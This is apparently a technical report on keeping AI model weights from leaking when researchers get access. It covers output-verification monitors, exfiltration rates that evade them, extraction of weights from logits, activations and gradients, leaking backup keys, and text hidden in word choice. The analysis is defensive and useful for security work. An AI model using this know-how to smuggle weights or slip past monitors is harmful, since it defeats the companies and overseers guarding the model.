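The company logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server checks a random sample. The server can process a prompt and its finished answer in a single pass, which is much faster than writing the answer token by token. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

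However, honest runs don't always match. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly and can reverse a near tie between two tokens. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this left about 2% of tokens uncertain. The checker therefore estimates how likely small numerical differences are to have produced the token the user received, and accepts the token if that likelihood is high enough. If the checker would accept k tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most log₂ k bits there, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two.

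Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave each model 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and allowed replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker left less than 0.5% of the information in the output available for theft. This is an upper limit for the prompts they tried, and a real attacker would probably achieve less with them. But an attacker might find prompts that produce more near ties, a possibility Rinberg and colleagues leave for future work.

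The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%), but the body gives it as 10⁻² per cent (0.01%). The smaller figure is more likely to be correct, since the paper's graphs also measure the rate in per cent. The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% would produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 1% would do so in more than 99%.

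Even the lower rate produces frequent false alarms if a single flagged token is enough to trigger one. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested this rule on series of 250 answers from four models. The rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of the honest series. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seeds, because those attacks used plausible tokens that the checker classed as suspicious but not dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine evidence from many tokens, so the rule was one strict reading of their method.

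Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead let evidence build up across answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch too large to be an ordinary near tie, and 0 otherwise. According to earlier tests, at most a fraction q of honest answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor sets λ, the weight it gives the new evidence, before it sees the answer. With honest traffic the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. If we allow another 0.5% for an error in q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a large mismatch.

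In the tests, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every attack by intruders who did not know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Intruders who knew the seeds could restrict themselves to near ties, and some escaped detection. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor caught none of these attacks within 250 answers, including one that sent about 0.03 bits per token.

These checks suit a public chatbot better than a research cluster. The 1% guarantee holds only if the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were during calibration, and researchers change all of these constantly. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the checking server is trustworthy, that the logs are complete and that the attacker can't influence the random numbers or predict which messages the server will check. Their analysis excludes side channels, such as information hidden in the timing of answers.

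### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit of verification with a one-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. They print the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but their result fits gigabytes. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would steal the model in one day. If verification leaves only 0.5% of it usable, or 5 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 200 days. Compression shortens the theft, since a 16-fold reduction leaves only 62.5 gigabytes to steal.

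| | Full-size model | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit only | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Egress limit and verification | 200 days | 12.5 days |

The unverified figures are a worst case. An attacker who took over all the traffic would leave every user without a proper answer, and the company would notice quickly. An attacker who used only a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long.

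Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of leak. A fast leak finishes before people can respond, for example when 10,000 compromised servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. The company therefore needs to cap the servers' combined traffic as well as the traffic from each one. An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, which gives security staff time to find and stop it. A slow leak takes months or years, and by then the model may no longer be worth stealing.

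An egress limit can turn a fast leak into an intermediate one, and verification can slow it further. In the example, compression shortens a 200-day theft to less than two weeks. The company would still have time to respond, but only if something alerted it to the theft.

A slow leak can still do harm. Models are improving so quickly that a competitor may have little use for weights that are 200 days old. But if a model could help someone build a weapon, it will still be dangerous after a better one is released.

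By the same arithmetic, an expiry date on a research grant is useful when the daily limit multiplied by the length of the grant is much less than the compressed size of the model. If the limit on the one-terabyte model is one gigabyte a day, a researcher with a five-day grant can take out at most 5 gigabytes, or 8% of the compressed weights. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one. The calculation fails if the researcher can renew the grant indefinitely or combine it with other people's.

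### When outputs are not small

All of this works only if legitimate outputs are much smaller than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues state that their bandwidth cap depends on the protected models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If the models aren't that much larger, the draft standard calls for other controls.

This premise may already be false for public services. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, 100 million users receive about 3 terabytes of text a day from a 3.6-terabyte model. A cap that allowed all this traffic would also let the entire uncompressed model out in little more than a day. If each user also received one image a day, the daily output would be about 153 terabytes, more than 40 times the model's size. The premise can also be false in research, since a dataset of activations can grow larger than the model it came from.

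Small models are difficult to protect with volume limits that allow normal traffic. A model with 7.5 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about one gigabyte at 1.15 bits, which is less than many researchers would move in an ordinary day.

Companies keep encrypted backups of their models, and Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who has copied a backup needs only the key, which is typically 256 bits long. At 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a compromised server could send out the key in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. The company would therefore have to apply the volume limit to the backups as well as to the servers that run the model, and keep the keys on machines that neither the backup systems nor those servers can reach.

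## Reading probabilities, activations and gradients

A researcher who can't open the weights file may still be able to work out some of the weights from numbers the model computes. If the model only multiplies by a matrix between two points where the researcher can read values, ordinary linear algebra can recover the matrix, but recovery is much harder if the model also applies a non-linear function between those points.

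### Logits and the output matrix

The logits are xU, where x is the final residual stream and U is the output matrix. Suppose x contains d numbers and the vocabulary has V tokens. In LLaMA-65B, d is 8,192 and V is 32,000. A researcher can collect the logits at N positions and stack them as the rows of a table, L. If X holds the N streams in the same way, then

L = XU

Each row of L has V numbers but is a combination of the d rows of U, so at most d rows of L can be independent. The number of independent rows, called the rank, therefore reveals the width of the stream, d.

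Because of rounding, no row is ever an exact combination of the others. The researcher can instead run a singular value decomposition, a standard way to measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and look for the point where the variation drops to almost nothing. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models and got the width right to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the result was 757 instead of 768, because that model barely uses the other 11 directions. Storing the weights of Llama-7B at 8 or 4 bits each did not hinder the method.

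The same calculation also returns U, but in unknown coordinates. For any invertible d × d matrix S,

(xS)(S⁻¹U) = xU

so streams xS with an output matrix S⁻¹U would give exactly the same logits. Most models rescale the final stream to a fixed length before multiplying by U, which in theory narrows S to a rotation or reflection. To exploit this, Carlini and colleagues would need about d²/2 sets of logits, or 8.4 million for a stream 4,096 wide, and they considered the calculation prohibitive for large models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) sets out a fuller algorithm that relies on the same fixed length.

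Commercial services did not return full logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding a large enough bias B to any four tokens puts them in the top five alongside the model's original first choice. Subtracting the first choice's log-probability and B from a biased token's log-probability gives the difference between the two tokens' original logits, since softmax shifts both log-probabilities by the same amount. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the full set of logits, up to a constant added to all of them.

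With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this method on five models that were available in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed every width they found.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering U |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
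| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues describe the changes only in general terms, but the defences they suggested include removing logit bias and refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities. Hiding log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because they could still recover logits by observing which token ranked first under different biases. This took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with a quarter of a request with log-probabilities.

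Later work has shown that probabilities carry as much information as logits. Softmax loses only a constant added to every logit, and subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others removes that constant. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to recover the final stream from a model's output, up to an unknown matrix like S. Anyone with permission to read full probabilities can therefore also read this last activation, which can help to reconstruct the prompt.

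None of this gets a thief much closer to a working model. U makes up about 0.4% of the weights of LLaMA-65B, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer. The model's width is a commercial secret, so the leak matters more when outside evaluators have access, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, than when the users are employees who already know the architecture.

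### Activations on both sides of a matrix

Inside the model, a researcher may be able to read the input of a matrix as well as its output. Suppose y = Wx, where x has d numbers, and the researcher reads both x and y at N positions. Placing the readings side by side as columns gives Y = WX. If N equals d and the inputs are independent, W = YX⁻¹. With more positions than that, the researcher can use least squares, which finds the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

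W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

A matrix of 8,192 by 28,672, a plausible size for the feed-forward network of a large model, has about 235 million weights, or 470 MB at two bytes each. Each position gives 8,192 input numbers and 28,672 output numbers. Solving for the weights takes 8,192 positions, which give 302 million numbers, or 604 MB.

The readings can therefore replace a copy of the matrix, but they are larger than the copy. At equal precision they always are, because the outputs alone are as large as W and the inputs add to that. Reading activations therefore doesn't get around an egress limit, provided the company applies the limit to activations too. The limit also has to be small compared with whatever the company wants to protect. At one gigabyte a day, someone could export these readings in about 15 hours.

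A limit on the number of positions is much weaker. The 8,192 positions are roughly 6,000 words of English, and the same text produces readings for every layer at once. Determining the matrix that turns the 28,672 numbers back into 8,192 takes 28,672 positions, or some 21,000 words. A researcher who could read every activation might thus need only a few dozen pages of text to determine most of the matrices in the model. A grant of one million positions would be more than 120 times the 8,192.

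*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on text classifiers made of BERT, a public language model, followed by one private linear layer. The attacker ran BERT on a separate computer to get the layer's inputs, and asked the service only for the outputs. In theory d + 1 inputs are enough, with the extra one needed because the layer adds a constant. For the larger version of BERT, where d is 768, the attacker used up to 1,536 inputs, and the copied classifier then agreed with the original on every test input.

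The attacker needed to know the inputs but did not have to choose them. Ordinary sentences from the task worked, so the company would have had trouble distinguishing the attack from normal use. The copy was worse when the owner had also fine-tuned BERT, because the attacker's inputs were then only approximately right. For one such classifier, which sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the attack took 1,821 queries. Its copy agreed with the original about ten percentage points less often than the copy made by the best existing method, which used 67,349 queries.

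Rounding affects the result less than one might expect. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and each output carries a random error that is a fraction ε of its typical size, the relative error in the recovered matrix is roughly

ε × √(d / (N − d))

The error is huge when N is barely above d, but falls to about ε when N is twice d. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 changes each number by less than 0.4%, so 16,384 positions would be enough to recover the example matrix quite accurately. Coarser rounding makes the copy less accurate but the readings smaller. At 4 bits per number, 16,384 positions take up 302 MB, less than the matrix itself at two bytes per weight. A thief who planned to repair the copy with further training might accept the lower accuracy.

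Poorly varied inputs are a bigger obstacle. In the first layer of many models, the attention heads receive only the embedding of each token, so a text with 3,000 different tokens gives at most 3,000 independent inputs, however long it is. Least squares cannot determine how W acts on directions those inputs don't cover. This protects W only partly, because a copy that is wrong in those directions will still work on similar text.

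### When a non-linear step comes between

The hypothetical grant near the start allowed reading the residual stream after layer 20. Twenty layers of attention and feed-forward networks separate the prompt from that reading, so no single equation y = Wx connects them. The weights are this well protected only when the stream is read in the middle of the model. Before the first layer, the stream is just the token's embedding, so anyone who reads it there for every token has copied the embedding matrix. After the last layer, combining the stream with the logits gives both the input and the output of U, which removes the uncertainty about S.

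Reading the stream just before and just after a feed-forward network is a harder case to judge. Subtracting one reading from the other gives the network's output, so the researcher has the input and output of a small non-linear system. In many recent models it has the form

y = W₃(σ(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

where σ is a smooth function applied to each number and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first product acts as a gate that controls how much of the second gets through.

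*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovers networks of this kind from chosen inputs and their outputs. The attack first nudges the input in pairs of directions to measure how the output curves, because the curvature depends on the rows of W₁. It then compares the outputs for x and −x, which separates the strength and sign of each gate from the rest of the network, and refines the estimates until the copy matches the original on new inputs.

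In 64-bit precision, the copies of six layers of Qwen3-0.6B had median output errors below 0.001%. The copies covered all 1,024 inputs but only 128 of the 1,024 outputs. When the model ran in bfloat16, as models commonly do, the median error on a smaller part of one layer was 4.6%, and only 2% of the recovered weights matched exactly. No run in ordinary precision reproduced every weight.

The method used between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries per layer. In the longest runs, the outputs it needed would fill about 29 GB at 8 bytes per number, while the weights it recovered would fill 13 MB at 2 bytes each. A volume limit that could barely slow the theft of a single matrix by least squares would therefore seriously hinder this method. Shi and Fu calculate that an attack would take from 27 hours to 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per query.

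An ordinary API doesn't allow this attack, because users can send only tokens. A research interface might, if it lets researchers write their own vectors into the model and read the next component's output. But Shi and Fu's method relies on inputs of very different sizes, and most models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each feed-forward network. A researcher who could write only to the stream could not vary the size of the network's input. Shi and Fu also consider it an unsolved problem to apply the method through a whole transformer, with its attention and residual connections.

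Some weights may be impossible to recover from outputs. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy network with a stream 64 numbers wide whose inputs varied in only eight directions. Of the 2,048 weights in its first matrix, 1,792 could change without affecting any output, so a thief would have no use for them. Real models are far larger and their inputs more varied, so the proportion could be very different.

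A thief could more practically train a new network to imitate each layer, using activations recorded before and after it, without recovering the exact weights. Neither Shi and Fu nor Khilar tested this on ordinary text, and it isn't clear how many recordings a large model would require. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that complete recovery of the weights was still impractical for models with billions of them. That survey concerns attackers outside the company, who have much less access than a researcher with permission to read activations.

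### Gradients

The gradient of yᵢ in y = Wx is row i of W, just as the gradient of a logit is a column of U. A researcher who can choose yᵢ as the loss and read the gradient at x gets one exact row per request, without least squares. In the earlier example, 28,672 requests would return the entire matrix. The gradients would total only 470 MB, because the researcher doesn't need to read any inputs.

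If the loss must depend on the model's final output, the gradient at a middle layer combines the effects of all the layers above it and changes with the prompt, so it no longer contains a row of any one matrix. But backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transpose of W, so someone who can read them on both sides of W can do the same least-squares calculation as with activations.

Gradients with respect to the weights are larger. There is one number for each weight, so at equal precision a full set is as large as the model. For a single position, the gradient for W is

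δxᵀ

where δ is the gradient at y, written as a column. Every row is a multiple of x, so permission to read this gradient includes permission to read the activation x.

These gradients don't normally contain the weights, but a researcher who writes the loss can make the gradient equal the weights by setting the loss to half the sum of the squared weights. Penalties of this kind are common in training, so the request would not look strange. The broadest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose for evaluators includes both gradients and custom losses, so it would reveal all the weights unless the interface prevented the loss from using them directly.

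The best-known proof about gradients concerns much simpler networks. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, considered companies that explain a model's decision by showing its gradient with respect to the input. For a linear model, a single gradient contains all the weights. They then studied networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

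Each unit is on when Aᵢ·x is positive and off otherwise. The gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on, so it stays constant until a unit switches. The algorithm uses binary search along a random line to find two nearby points with different gradients. If only one unit has switched between them, the difference is wᵢAᵢ or its negative. After finding all h units this way, the algorithm uses further queries to work out the signs.

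Milli and colleagues proved that, if the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, this recovers an equivalent network with high probability from a number of queries proportional to h log h. Without gradients, the number of queries would have to grow with h times the number of inputs.

They also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients as well as their answers. For a small network that read handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, describes a later method, MEGEX, that trains a copy from gradients without any of the original data.

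The proof doesn't carry over to transformers. Their feed-forward networks usually use smooth activation functions, so there is no sharp change in the gradient to search for, and attention adds further complications. Carlini and colleagues add that attacks on simple networks also don't work on language models because users supply tokens and can't adjust an input by a tiny amount. A research interface that accepts vectors removes this second obstacle.

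### Keeping a read narrower than the weights

Limiting what each request returns matters more than limiting the number of requests. The limits below would block or greatly slow the methods described here, though a better attack could make some of these limits less effective.

| Read | Limit | Research it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | A fixed list of tokens, shorter than the stream is wide | Studies of the full range of possible next tokens |
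| Residual stream | One middle layer | Tracing a calculation from component to component |
| Numbers inside a feed-forward network | A fixed set of units, such as 100 out of 28,672 | Searching a whole layer for interesting units |
| Outputs for vectors the researcher writes in | Far fewer than ten million requests per network | Probably very little |
| Gradients at the input | Losses based on the final output; one number returned per token | Studies of the gradient's direction |
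| Gradients of the weights | Used by the host for training but not returned | Detailed studies of how training changes a model |

Limiting the logits a researcher can read hides the stream's width, because rank can reveal the width only when the researcher has logits for more tokens than the stream has numbers. An evaluator who runs multiple-choice tests may need only the logits for A, B, C and D. The list of tokens has to stay the same for the whole grant, or the researcher could assemble a full set of logits four at a time. Limiting the units similarly restricts how much of a weight matrix a researcher can recover. A researcher who reads the input to the example matrix and 100 of its 28,672 outputs can recover at most 100 rows, or 0.3% of the matrix.

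A company could also keep the number of positions below d. With 4,000 positions, the readings would leave W undetermined in more than half of the 8,192 input directions. But 4,000 positions come from about 3,000 words of text, which is too little for most statistical work, and several researchers could get around the limit by pooling their readings. Restricting the layer hinders research less, because a researcher can still collect a million positions from a layer where no simple equation recovers the weights.

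The host can also return a summary of the activations. The researcher submits a direction, and the host returns only the residual stream's component in that direction, which is one number per position instead of 8,192. This is enough to use a probe that the researcher has already trained. The host has to limit the number of directions, because the researcher could reconstruct the whole vector from the results for 8,192 independent ones.

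Adding noise protects a model's weights less than it seems to. In Khilar's toy model, noise as large as the logits still left the width visible, although the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. By the formula above, a researcher with one million positions could still recover the example matrix to within about 1% if each output carried random noise equal to 10% of its size. Adding noise to the inputs as well would distort the estimate, but a researcher who knew the amount of noise could correct for much of the distortion. Milli and colleagues found that averaging each gradient over slightly altered copies of the input made almost no difference to their attack.

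Rounding does more harm to attacks on non-linear networks. Shi and Fu ran the model in 64-bit precision but rounded the outputs it returned. The median error of their copy was 0.8% with 32-bit outputs, 1.9% with 16-bit floating point and 8.0% with bfloat16. A company can round to bfloat16 with little effect on most research if the model already runs in that format.

Noise can hinder a researcher more than it hinders a thief, who collects enough readings anyway to average the noise away. Suppose a researcher is looking for an effect that changes an activation by 1%, and the host adds 10% noise. Averaging about 900 readings would reduce the error to a third of the effect. That is easy in a study of thousands of prompts but impossible for someone trying to explain a single answer. Repeating the same prompt 900 times wouldn't help, because the host has to add the same noise each time to prevent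 anyone from averaging it away.

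## Running research code beside the weights

Restricting a researcher to one middle layer can stop activations from revealing the weights, but the activations can still be too large to export quickly. Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe on a million activation vectors from a model whose residual stream is 10,000 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, the vectors take up 20 GB. Exporting them under an egress limit of 1 GB a day would take 20 days, although the finished probe has only about 10,000 weights, or 20 KB.

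Sparse autoencoders need far more data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or legal citations. For an activation x, the network computes

f = max(Ex + b, 0)

x̂ = Df + c

where E and D are learned matrices and b and c are learned vectors. The vector f might hold 100,000 numbers, one for each direction in the dictionary, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from them. Training minimises

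|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second pushes most of the fᵢ to zero.

Researchers commonly train these networks on 500 million activations or more. At the same width, 500 million activations take up 10 TB, ten times the size of a one-terabyte model. Sending them out at one gigabyte a day would take 27 years. A limit high enough to send them out in a week would also be high enough to send out the whole model in about 17 hours.

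The analysis therefore has to run where the data is. If the autoencoder trains on machines inside the boundary, the software can compute activations in batches and discard each batch after use, so nobody has to store all 10 TB. The trained autoencoder can also be large. With 100,000 directions, E and D hold two billion numbers, or 4 GB. But it can stay inside too, while the researcher takes out single directions of 20 KB each, or lists of the texts that activate them. The new problem is that the researcher's code has to run very close to the weights.

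### From a script to an intervention graph

NNsight, a Python library from Northeastern University, lets researchers write experiments on a model's internals and run them on somebody else's computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs these experiments. It hosts large open models for researchers free of charge (NDIF, *Get Started*). *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design.

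In one example of NNsight's use, a researcher gives the open model Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and wants to see what the model predicts after setting three numbers inside the feed-forward network of layer 16 to 10. The researcher writes a few lines of PyTorch, a standard Python library for neural networks, inside a marked block. NNsight records the operations as a graph before running them: get the numbers at layer 16, select three of them at the last position, set those to 10, get the logits, and save them.

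Getters and setters connect this graph to the model's own calculation. A getter passes a value from the model to the researcher's operations, and a setter passes a result back. An experiment can use a value from layer 5 to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same run, because layer 5 has finished by the time layer 20 runs. The researcher can write the graph without the weights, and NNsight can check that the matrices have compatible shapes before it sends anything.

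NNsight then sends the prompt and the graph to NDIF, which already has the model in memory. The server inserts the researcher's operations between the model's steps, runs the prompt and returns only the values marked for saving. In the example, the edited model continues the sentence with "lie".

The amount of data that leaves depends on where the researcher finishes the calculation. The published example saves the logits for the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 numbers per position, and finds the highest one on the researcher's own computer. Finding it inside the block would return a single token ID instead.

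NDIF keeps one copy of each model loaded and shares it among users. To keep users' experiments separate, the original design blocked direct access to the stored weights and allowed only whitelisted operations. Researchers could imitate a change to a weight by changing the activations that the weight affects.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured NDIF's speed with activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. They used batches of 32 sentences and models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. On a dedicated machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had loaded the models in advance, and patching remotely added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster overall for models with three billion weights or more.

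In a comparison with Petals, which spreads a model's layers across many people's computers, NDIF was about equally fast at ordinary prediction. NDIF was much faster at patching, which it ran entirely on the server, returning only a score. Petals had to send activations to the user's computer and back.

These tests show that moving the code to the data works well for open models, but not that it would protect a secret one. NDIF's users can read the input and output of every component, so on a secret model they could recover most of the weight matrices with the least-squares calculation in the previous section. In a July 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, David Bau, who works on the project, proposed protecting closed models with egress limits so tight that stealing a very large model would take all the users' combined bandwidth for many months or years. Such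 limits are practical only because researchers can do their analysis on the server and download very little.

### What the server runs now

NDIF's NNsight library has changed a great deal since 2024. According to the documentation for version 0.6.2, the library captures the researcher's code and runs it directly in a separate thread, which pauses until the model reaches the layer the code requests. The code then works on the real activations. In version 0.8.4, which NDIF released in November 2026, researchers likewise write "ordinary Python" inside the block, and they can run the same code on a laptop or on NDIF.

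In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed the library to send functions in remote requests as source code, so that the researcher and the server could use different versions of Python. Researchers can also send their own Python modules with a request. This is convenient, but source code requires much more checking by the server than a list of known operations.

The package description for version 0.8.4 sets out no rules for remote code. NDIF's documentation from January 2026 lists a "Python Module Whitelist" for remote execution, which suggests that the server restricts which libraries the code can use. A whitelist alone is fairly weak protection, because Python objects hold references to other objects, and a determined programmer can often follow them to functions the whitelist was meant to exclude. NDIF may also isolate the code in other ways, and it has less to protect because the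 weights are public.

The current version also documents a way to run parts of the model out of order. Researchers use it to pass an activation from a middle layer straight to the output matrix and see which token that activation makes most likely. On a secret model, this feature would be dangerous if researchers could supply any vector, because a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else makes a matrix return one of its columns or rows. A few thousand such vectors would return the entire matrix. A company adapting NNsight for its own models would have to remove the feature or restrict it to genuine activations.

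### How much freedom to give the code

A company could build its own service in one of three ways.

| Design | Research it allows | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operations | Methods that company engineers have built in | Its own code and its limits on what each operation returns |
| Restricted language | New combinations of permitted operations | The program that carries out requests, and every combination it accepts |
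| Arbitrary code | Almost anything | The researcher, or whatever confines the code |

With fixed operations, the researcher supplies only data, such as prompts, labels or a vector to add to the residual stream. Company engineers write all the code that runs, so a researcher with a new method has to wait for an engineer to build it.

Commenters on Shlegeris's October 2025 post welcoming Tinker discussed how much research this would support. One guessed that a significant majority of interpretability work on frontier models would be possible if researchers could record residual streams and add vectors to them, even at a single layer. Another thought that the field had largely moved away from complicated edits to attention heads and now worked mostly with the residual stream. These were only impressions, but they suggest that a few operations could support much of the field's research.

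One reply objected that each added operation makes the interface more complex, and that users might combine operations in ways that break its security rules. It added that if a researcher's function ran on the researcher's own computer, the server would have to stop partway through a prompt and wait for the result. Others pointed out that running the function on the server avoids this delay. One commenter had done this with vLLM, a common program for running models, and never noticed a slowdown. But this makes security harder, because the server then runs code that someone else wrote.

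A restricted language limits what that code can do. NNsight's original graph was such a language, and researchers could combine its operations into experiments that the host had never thought of. According to one commenter, NNsight's engineers saw little risk of malicious code because the permitted operations were so simple. At least for the graph design, that is a reasonable response to the fear that a request could take over the server, but it does little to address the fear of leaks, because copying a matrix requires only simple operations. The same commenter added that allowing any remote code gives attackers far more to work with than allowing none, and that the benefit might not justify the risk.

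Anthropic's Garçon, an internal research system from 2021, let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this made it unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, so each needed their own. In their example, a model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, which means at least thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs per researcher.

Running research code on a separate copy of the model protects other users but not the weights. If the code runs in the same program as the model, it can read the weights from memory, compress them and hide them in its results. The company can cut off the code's network access and cap its output, but it can't stop the code from reading the weights.

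For a powerful secret model, fixed operations look like the best default. They are the least flexible option, but a company can recover some flexibility by adding popular methods to the list and reviewing unusual code case by case. A restricted language makes more sense for models that would do less harm if stolen, or for researchers who already have access to the weights for other reasons.

### Weight enclaves and signed code

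The March 2026 draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues takes the strict approach further. It is meant to withstand the best-resourced state operations, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for an AI company that is close to fully automating its research.

The standard puts all sensitive work on a network that has no outside connections and may span several buildings. It divides that network according to what code can run in each part.

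| Place | What runs there | Rules for code |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning, ordinary use and interpretability of protected models | Only tested and cryptographically signed programs; no interactive coding |
| Confined environments outside the enclave | Experiments that AI models write and run | Code may run without full human review, but with limited privileges |
| Rest of the network | Other development, including work with lower-risk models | Approved software in principle, with allowance for speed |

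To study a protected model, a researcher would write a program outside the enclave and probably try it on a smaller model first. The company would then test and sign the program. Inside the enclave, the program could use as much activation data as it needed, and only its results would have to cross the capped connection. The standard also suggests that a protected model could save bandwidth by sending brief research plans to less capable models outside, which would carry them out.

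The security case for allowing only signed code is strong. Somebody who hijacks a researcher's account can't type a command that copies the weights, because the machine runs only signed programs. Reviewers see the code before it runs, and the company keeps a log that reveals tampering. An AI agent can still write and run its own experiments quickly, but only on machines that don't hold protected weights.

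The standard slows exploratory work, where each result determines the next step. The AI agent that edited the Qwen models could send 50 requests per search. It sent only two types of request, so one signed program could have handled them all, with the prompts and layer numbers as data. If each request had needed a new program that took one working day to test and sign, a search would have taken up to ten weeks. The agent also spent time analysing the weights freely in a Python session, which the standard forbids.

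As a compromise, a company could sign a program with a fixed set of operations once, then let researchers call it as often as they like, since the standard permits API access to the enclave. It could also sign a program that runs NNsight-style graphs. That would restore much of the flexibility, but each graph is itself a kind of program, and nobody would have tested or signed it. The rule about signed code would then protect the model only to the extent that the graph language restricted what a graph could do.

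Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether chips with the required security features will be available by their target of 2028 or 2029, or whether checks on the sequence of operations are feasible for interpretability and other expected work. They haven't set specific bandwidth limits. They acknowledge that company background checks may be too weak for the threat they describe, in which case governments would have to help. This version contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI, although many defences against spies would also restrict it.

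Keeping the analysis on the company's systems makes an expiry date more useful. When a grant ends, the company can refuse new runs and delete the researcher's stored activations and autoencoders. The researcher keeps only the results already exported, so the size and content of those results matter more than the length of the grant.

### Results small enough to release

A company can grant access to each type of result separately. The table gives the sizes of several results computed from the million activations at the start of this section, assuming two bytes per number or token.

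| Result | Size |
|---|---|
| Every activation | 20 GB |
| A 100-token description of each activation | 200 MB |
| The average product of every pair of numbers in the vector | 100 MB |
| One probe score per position | 2 MB |
| The average activation | 20 KB |
| The probe's accuracy over all positions | About 20 bits |

Probe scores suit this approach well. The researcher sends labelled prompts, and the host trains the probe inside the enclave and returns only the scores or the accuracy. Accuracy alone leaks almost nothing, but it can mislead. A probe that seems to detect lies may be detecting long answers, which a researcher usually notices by looking at the highest-scoring examples. The host can easily support that check by returning the index numbers of the top-scoring prompts, since the researcher already has their text.

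Averages and other aggregates can reveal a model's weights. Least squares can recover a weight matrix from just two totals, the products of the inputs with each other and the products of the outputs with the inputs. A researcher who could request both could calculate the matrix without seeing a single activation. A host can allow averages of one layer's activations over many prompts, but should refuse products of a matrix's inputs and outputs. The host also needs to set a minimum number of positions for each average, because the average of one activation is the activation itself.

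Text descriptions are the newest of these outputs. One way to produce them is to train a language model to take an activation vector as part of its input and answer questions about the vector.

Text is useful for access control because it is small and a reviewer can read it. A 100-token description takes up about 200 bytes, a hundredth of the size of the vector it describes. It gives a researcher little help in recovering weights, provided the company controls the model that writes it. If researchers could train that model themselves, they could teach it to hide numbers in its choice of words. A description with no hidden numbers can still reveal a secret, such as the contents of a confidential prompt, and a limit on the amount of text wouldn't catch that.

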